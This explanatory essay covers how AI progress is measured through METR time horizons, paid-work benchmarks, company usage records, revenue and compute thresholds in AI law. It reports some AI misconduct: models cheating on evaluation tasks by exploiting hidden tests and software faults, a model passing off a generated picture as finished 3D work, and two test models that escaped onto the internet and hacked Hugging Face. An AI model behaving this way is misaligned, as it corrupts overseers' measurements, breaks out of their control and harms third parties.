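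The other two rules are both biased. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it did not do, while counting it as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. If cheating counts as failure, a model appears less capable the more it cheats. This is a problem in a safety test, because a very capable model that is inclined to cheat is more worrying than its horizon suggests. Finding hidden tests and exploiting software faults also take skill, some of which is useful for hacking.

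METR points out that the amount of cheating depends partly on the test, including the wording of its instructions. METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks for version 1.1 because models could easily cheat on them. Better tasks should therefore help, but more capable models may also find faults that earlier models missed. Another reason for some caution about the report is that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

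### Longer tasks and work that needs judgement

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tried to deal with the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks related to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

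The new tasks make it possible to test stronger models, but the times humans need to complete them are mostly estimates. This weakens the time horizon's link to measured human work, which was its original appeal. If experts overestimate the times for all tasks by the same proportion, the growth rate will still be right, but if they overestimate the longest tasks most, horizons will seem to grow faster than they do.

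The open-ended tasks address a more basic limitation of measuring the horizon on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the horizon could keep doubling while AI improved much more slowly at work like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months or years whether the choice was good.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design a test of AI systems for METR's research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

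AI improved substantially at this kind of work within a year, although METR would still not use the designs it produces. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on designing tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". But there are only a few tasks of this kind, and the ratings depend on the opinions of METR's staff, so nobody can yet draw a trend like the one for software. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

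Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AGI is a useful milestone, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. People who expect AI to automate its own research soon can point to the rapid growth on checkable tasks and the improvement in designing tests. Both sides would learn most from whether the ratings for judgement keep rising over the next few generations of models.

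METR no longer relies on time horizons alone. The November update also includes a capability index. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks without relying on a time horizon. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. It used much more of Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

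## Economic value and work done in practice

Measures of economic value start from the work people pay for, whereas METR picks tasks that someone can score, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. Employers usually spend more on work that matters more to them, so researchers can use prices as rough weights for tasks instead of inventing their own. Very large effects should also be hard to miss, because if AI came to do much of the world's work, wages, prices or output would have to change, however uneven AI's abilities were.

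In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids the disputes about AGI because it doesn't depend on whether the system resembles a person or which tasks it fails at. But economic effects can arrive late, as they did with electricity in factories, so it might not be clear that AI meets the definition until long after the change has begun. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs in tests built from paid work and in records of the work that people hand over to AI.

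### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quotation for a client as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards that are available online. Experts in the occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and either choose the better one or call a tie.

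The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on work that clients bought. Its creators paid experienced freelancers on the website Upwork an average of $41 each for samples of old projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the collection has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in fees. An AI agent, a system that can use software and take many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. Human judges, taking the view of a reasonable client, decide whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

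The first results, published about a month apart, gave opposite impressions. The best model on GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professionals on just under half of the tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

The gap had widened by February 2026, when *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two tests with APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

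| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder | Real freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Video, 3D models, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Experts comparing two pieces of work | An AI with a checklist | Experts comparing two pieces of work |
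| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### Why the scores were so far apart

Task length does not seem to explain the gap between models' results on the RLI and GDPval, even though an RLI project takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task. APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all, yet models did much worse on them than on GDPval (no doubt partly because their creators made them difficult on purpose). The RLI itself provides better evidence. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, grouped projects by the hours freelancers had needed and found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

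This result also means that a time horizon for the RLI would not be useful, because METR's formula assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. That assumption holds reasonably well for software, but not for the RLI's mix of work.

The kind of work seems to explain much more of the gap. The RLI uses projects that judges could assess by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards multimedia. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours. AI systems were generally weaker at such work than at writing and research.

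The agents also had poor tools. In one of the main setups, they worked on Linux computers, which cannot run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use free alternatives. The first round of tests allowed one hour per project, with little of the relevant software installed. Many freelancers would also have failed under those conditions, so the 2.5% probably understated what the models could do.

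GDPval tasks are easier than the jobs they sample. The worker gets one complete set of instructions with only the necessary files, and never has to ask the client what they meant or consider company policy. Freelance projects are more self-contained, so this simplification distorts the RLI less. Brand and Burnham also estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks now concern the past. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

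GDPval and the RLI draw their tasks from the economy, but neither headline score weights them by money, although such weighting was the main appeal of measuring economic value. GDPval includes 30 tasks from each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it. On the RLI, a $50 project would count as much as a $5,000 one, so an agent could complete half the projects while earning far less than half the fees.

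### Scores later in 2026

The best automation rate on the RLI rose more than sixfold in about eight months. The numbers of projects in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

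The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a negligible difference. With 240 projects, the sampling error at Fable 5's score is about five percentage points either way, too little to explain the rise.

A better setup accounts for some of the improvement. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticises each draft until it approves the work or the budget runs out. It is hard to say how much this helped. Brand and Burnham report that an earlier upgrade, with more software and a much longer time limit, was already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. That suggests a good part of the improvement comes from the newer models, though it doesn't show how much the AI critic helped.

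The Center for AI Safety budgeted $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. If Opus 4.8 had spent its whole budget every time, 240 attempts would have cost $12,000 and produced 20 acceptable results, at $600 each. The same rough calculation gives about $950 for Fable 5. The clients originally paid freelancers about $600 per project on average, so handing everything to AI would have saved them nothing, even before they paid someone to find the good results. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished under budget, and a sensible client would use AI only for the kinds of work it does well. Even so, the automation rate can rise while clients save very little.

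The failures are often hard to spot. In one project, the agents had to redesign a bathroom and deliver both a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the researchers tried an AI judge. They adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tested it on two models not used in the adjustment. The AI judge passed more projects than the human judges did for both models: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. To catch a fake like the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work current AI is worst at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), so it may be good enough for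 comparing models.

That distinction matters for reading the newest GDPval results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the test, in which an AI judge compares the models' work. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share

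1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, so the three models are practically level. But the ratings come only from comparisons between models, with no professional's work among them, and nobody can convert 1866 into a figure comparable with the 74% of February.

### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Tests of paid work still depend on someone choosing the tasks. Records of what people delegate to AI avoid this problem but have others. The most detailed public records come from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them. It published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026.

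According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If requests were split evenly between these two kinds of task, agents would succeed on 52%. If monitoring made up three quarters of requests, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

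OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, which could well make the success rate understate progress rather than overstate it. In an earlier report with a different subtitle, *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. People tend to give harder work to an agent they trust more, which would hold down the success rate.

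The September report also explains how OpenAI made its earlier estimates. An AI classifier read the records, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. It has since updated the method, but such estimates deserve some suspicion because the RLI's AI judge passed more than twice as many projects as human judges did.

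Unaided success is a strict standard, and an agent can be valuable without meeting it. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In a hypothetical choice OpenAI gave its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Because the choice was hypothetical, the answers are weak evidence of the agents' precise value. But people don't usually rate a tool that highly when more than half of their longer attempts with it fail, unless the successes or partial results are worth a lot.

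Google has published less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure measures something different from OpenAI's success rates, since a change that needed one sentence of guidance would count the same as one that a person mostly wrote.

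### Benchmark trends against these records

Naam bases his criticism of benchmark trends on data from OpenAI and Google. He compares the companies' time horizons with those that models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would imply on METR's chart. When he matches the models, the implied horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the implied horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

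Twelve minutes seems impossible to reconcile with agents that finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's formula shows how both can be roughly true. Suppose that every task in OpenAI's two groups sits at the middle of its group on a doubling scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The log odds of success in October were then −0.16 and −0.62, so they fell by

β = 0.62 − 0.16 = 0.46

for one doubling of length. Working back from 2.8 hours, success reaches 50% at 2.8 / 2^(0.16/0.46), or about 2.2 hours. Getting from 50% to 80% takes another 1.39 in log odds, which at this shallow slope means three more halvings, down to about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the other column.

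| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These are crude estimates from two points each, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest why people looking at the same records disagree about the pace of progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

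One of the three objections Naam's article lists to his argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into a horizon is indirect, and METR had warned in May that its own measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. But only a very large conversion error would close the gap. If the conversion made horizons five times too long, the 33-fold ratio would still be nearly sevenfold.

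Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of the company, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is ahead. Even a large lead would not change the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, because they compare benchmark estimates with workplace records for matched models.

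The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a real request may depend on a missing file or on an idea that doesn't work. A model might have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on feasible tasks. If 10% of the requests it receives are impossible, its measured 80% horizon falls to about 11 minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Researchers working alone would fail on those requests too, but the companies' figures include no human success rate for comparison.

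Impossible tasks distort the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon. The gap at 50% is smaller but still large, with METR's November estimate of about a working week (40 hours) some 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records. Naam therefore seems right that horizons from benchmarks don't carry over to everyday research, though the ratios at 80% probably exaggerate the problem. The slow growth at 80% offers only limited reassurance, because a company that can easily check results may benefit greatly from agents that succeed half the time.

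### Revenue

An AI company's reported revenue, which seems to be the most direct measure of what customers think AI is worth, can change by billions of dollars depending on the accounting method. In September 2026, many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) at $70 billion. Axios (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

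Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $20 on to the developer. The developer can report either $100 or $20 in sales, though the model is equally capable in both cases. Both accounting methods can be legitimate, but a chart that used one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic would mostly show the difference between the methods.

Revenue growth also depends on the period measured. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year. By the end of November the annualized figure was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, although OpenAI describes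 itself as growing rapidly. The company's revenue that autumn could therefore be described as nearly tripling over a year or as flat over two months.

Even accurately reported revenue is an imperfect measure of the work AI does, because it depends on price as well as usage. If a developer halves its price and customers use 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter while people get more work out of the model. Prices may also be too low to last. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue. The $100 billion profit test for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted would have had much the same problem, because profit also depends on price.

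Spending on AI inside a company is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says its median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at customer list prices, 62% more than in September. The company acknowledges that the rise could reflect a move to more expensive models as well as more work.

### Jobs, and why value comes late

A November 2026 report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

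The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and higher interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced recruitment, so it does not measure how many jobs AI has taken. AI can hardly explain the start of the decline in April 2023, when GPT-4 had been out for only a month and had a time horizon of under four minutes, though it might explain more of what followed.

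Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That total relies on employers' own explanations and excludes positions that companies decided not to fill. If the Burning Glass report is right about hiring, a count of layoffs would leave out most of AI's effect on jobs.

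Ability can also improve for some time before it saves anybody much work. Imagine that a task takes a person three hours, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task anyway. The average time saved is

180p − 30 minutes,

where p is the agent's chance of success. At OpenAI's March rate of 23%, the saving is 11 minutes. At October's 46%, it is 53 minutes, nearly five times as much for twice the success rate. If checking took 45 minutes instead, the March agent would have wasted time on average. Economic value can therefore stay near zero through years of real progress and then rise quickly, and a forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would be caught out.

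Useful agents create economic value only when people use them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied usage records for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and the share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Almost everyone at OpenAI had come to use Codex, but adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The tasks that people still have to do can also slow a company down. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

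The delay may not matter for some risks, such as mass unemployment, which could hardly happen without appearing in employment figures. Other risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, don't depend on a market, so tracking revenue would give no warning of them.

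## Training-compute thresholds in law

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute, a measure available before a model exists, to decide which models and developers have special duties. The first major rule of this kind was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the US government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same 10^26 threshold in their laws.

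### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer decides how large a model will be and how much text to train it on before training starts. Those two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N includes only these active parameters.

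A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the American one. Nobody has to test the model to get this number, which was a big advantage in 2023, when there were few good tests of dangerous abilities.

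Compute was also a fairly good guide to ability at the time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, and outside estimates for the far more capable GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 therefore roughly separated GPT-4 from weaker models, and no known model had reached 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to exceed 10^26. Such high thresholds also spared universities and small companies, which could not afford training runs of that size.

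### The rules as they stand

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None for models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission can designate models below the threshold | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
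| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

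The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law.

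SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It includes no comparable power to designate a single model. Every frontier developer must publish certain information when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

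New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### A filter, and what it can miss

Heim and Koessler recommend using a training-compute threshold as a first filter. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing, and the regulator can then leave it alone. Missing a dangerous model is much harder to correct, because nobody has to examine a model that stays below the threshold. The case for the filter therefore depends on nearly all dangerous models being large.

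The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments could not count on this, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from September 2023, which Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed seven months later. By the formula above, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 or so for Falcon (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens).

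Hooker's example does not by itself refute the filter, because both models were far below every legal threshold for general-purpose AI. The companies that spend the most can also use better methods, so one might expect the most capable model in any year to be among the largest. But a fixed threshold does not capture that pattern, because it stays the same while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Hooker proposed adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining several measures of risk.

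Until recently, forecasters mostly expected fixed thresholds to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations by 2028. One model exceeded 10^26 operations in early 2025, and Epoch AI expected the number to reach around 30 within about two years if trends continued. Both projections assumed that developers would keep making their training runs larger.

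### Why the same compute now buys more

By published estimates, better algorithms and data cut the compute that language models needed for a given ability by roughly two thirds each year in the decade to 2023. If that rate continued, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Soon afterwards, a developer could reproduce it without triggering even the EU's presumption.

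Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can hide much of the compute used to produce a model. The model in the earlier example could write five trillion tokens of training text for a student model with 20 billion parameters. Writing each token takes only about two operations for each of the larger model's parameters, because the larger model is not being trained.

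| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the large model | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Writing the training text | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training the small model | 6 × 10^23 |

Under the EU AI Act's recitals, a model's training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. But the last two steps without the first total only 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

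Reinforcement learning can greatly improve some abilities without an equally large increase in compute. An estimate in the forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts pretraining for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 3 × 10^24 operations, which matches the formula for its 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The same estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times as much. Yet on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5. The extra compute did help with factual recall, as GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on the SimpleQA test and R1 about 30%.

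Computation at the time of use doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to produce a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses 1,000 times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute stays the same. A customer could therefore get much more ability out of a model long after its developer had decided that the law did not apply.

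### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, he added that most Claude models released that year had used less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and many had used far less, including models that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

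Anthropic's chief science officer went further in an article published on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a poor guide to ability, and AI is making research itself more productive. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. (He thinks pretraining loss tracks ability better, though he has doubts about using it as a limit.)

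According to a note shared by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model and had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it, but expected future models to be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models were still under the threshold, even though they were much more capable.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and outsiders cannot calculate them because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models or how much data it trains them on. This weakens one of the main arguments for compute, that outsiders can check it. They can check it for open models such as DeepSeek's, but their estimates for closed models were apparently too high.

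The legal effect depends on whether a duty attaches to the model or to its developer. The following developers are hypothetical.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in revenue, no model above 5 × 10^25 | Presumption applies to its models above 10^25 | Not a frontier developer |
| $20 billion in revenue, an old model at 2 × 10^26 and a better new one at 5 × 10^25 | Presumption applies to both | A large frontier developer, but the new model is not a frontier model |
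| $50 million in revenue, one model at 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumption applies | A frontier developer with lighter duties |
| $20 billion in revenue, no model above 5 × 10^24 | Duties apply only if the Commission designates a model | Not a frontier developer |

The second row may be closest to Anthropic's position, because "most" leaves open that at least one of its models exceeded 10^26. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and the company's revenue makes it a large one. But a California State Assembly analysis describes the required framework as applying "to the developer's frontier models". The duty to publish information at release and the law's definitions of critical incidents also cover only frontier models. A developer can therefore be fully subject to SB 53 even if most of the law doesn't apply to its most capable model. The whistleblower protections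 are an exception because they cover the developer's employees.

New York's law has much the same weakness, because it uses the same threshold for frontier models. The EU is in a better position, because a model trained with a ninth of the compute that the American laws require would still trigger the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the EU threshold. But the Commission would first have to notice such a model, and a provider has no duty to notify it of an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations.

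The disclosure may change little in the short term. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and large developers test their main models for dangerous abilities under their own policies anyway. But if a company stopped testing, a state that wanted to enforce the law against it would first have to show that the model had used more than 10^26 operations in training, and many of the best models would fall below that threshold.

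### A lower threshold

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. This would bring American laws into line with the EU's and cover many more models. The new threshold would also need revising before long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about two years of progress.

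The main objection is that more small companies would have to comply. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks criticised a federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He described the bill as written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

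A rough calculation supports the word "eventually". Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations, which takes about seven million chip-hours, costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. A well-funded startup can already afford the smaller run, and newer chips will make it cheaper. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most startups from the heaviest duties, so Sacks's objection is stronger against a lower threshold used alone than against one that applies only to large companies.

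Lowering the compute threshold would not fix every gap in these laws. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said OpenAI did not have to report the hack because it fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold concerns the incident, so changing the compute threshold would have made no difference. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

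### Rules based on the company

Another response is to regulate companies based on their size or spending, without requiring that any one model be large. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and how much AI research they do in California. A company that met this definition would be covered even if it used only 10^24 operations to train its best model.

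Kaplan's argument gives some support to this approach. If companies still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, their total compute use may remain a good sign of who is at the frontier even when the size of their largest training run no longer is. A company that trains eight models with 8 × 10^25 operations each has used 6.4 × 10^26 operations in total, but it has no frontier model under the current American definitions.

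Revenue is a poor substitute for research spending, because a company can do advanced work for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars without a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company, and auditors already check company accounts. It would be harder to separate spending on frontier research from spending on ordinary work, such as a bank's fraud detection.

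Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address a similar problem because they want to limit how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable, which requires defining that activity. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work, so the definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities research. Some safety work and products for customers would be exempt. Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies could then not use their remaining compute for safety. Their proposal would limit research directly, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A regulator could still use the same compute accounts to decide which companies to examine.

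Company-based rules can miss dangerous models too. A small firm might spend little to distil a capable model from a larger one or remove the safeguards from an open model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state before SB 53, questioned thresholds based only on general features of a developer and favoured combining compute with other measures. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover as it puts the law into practice.

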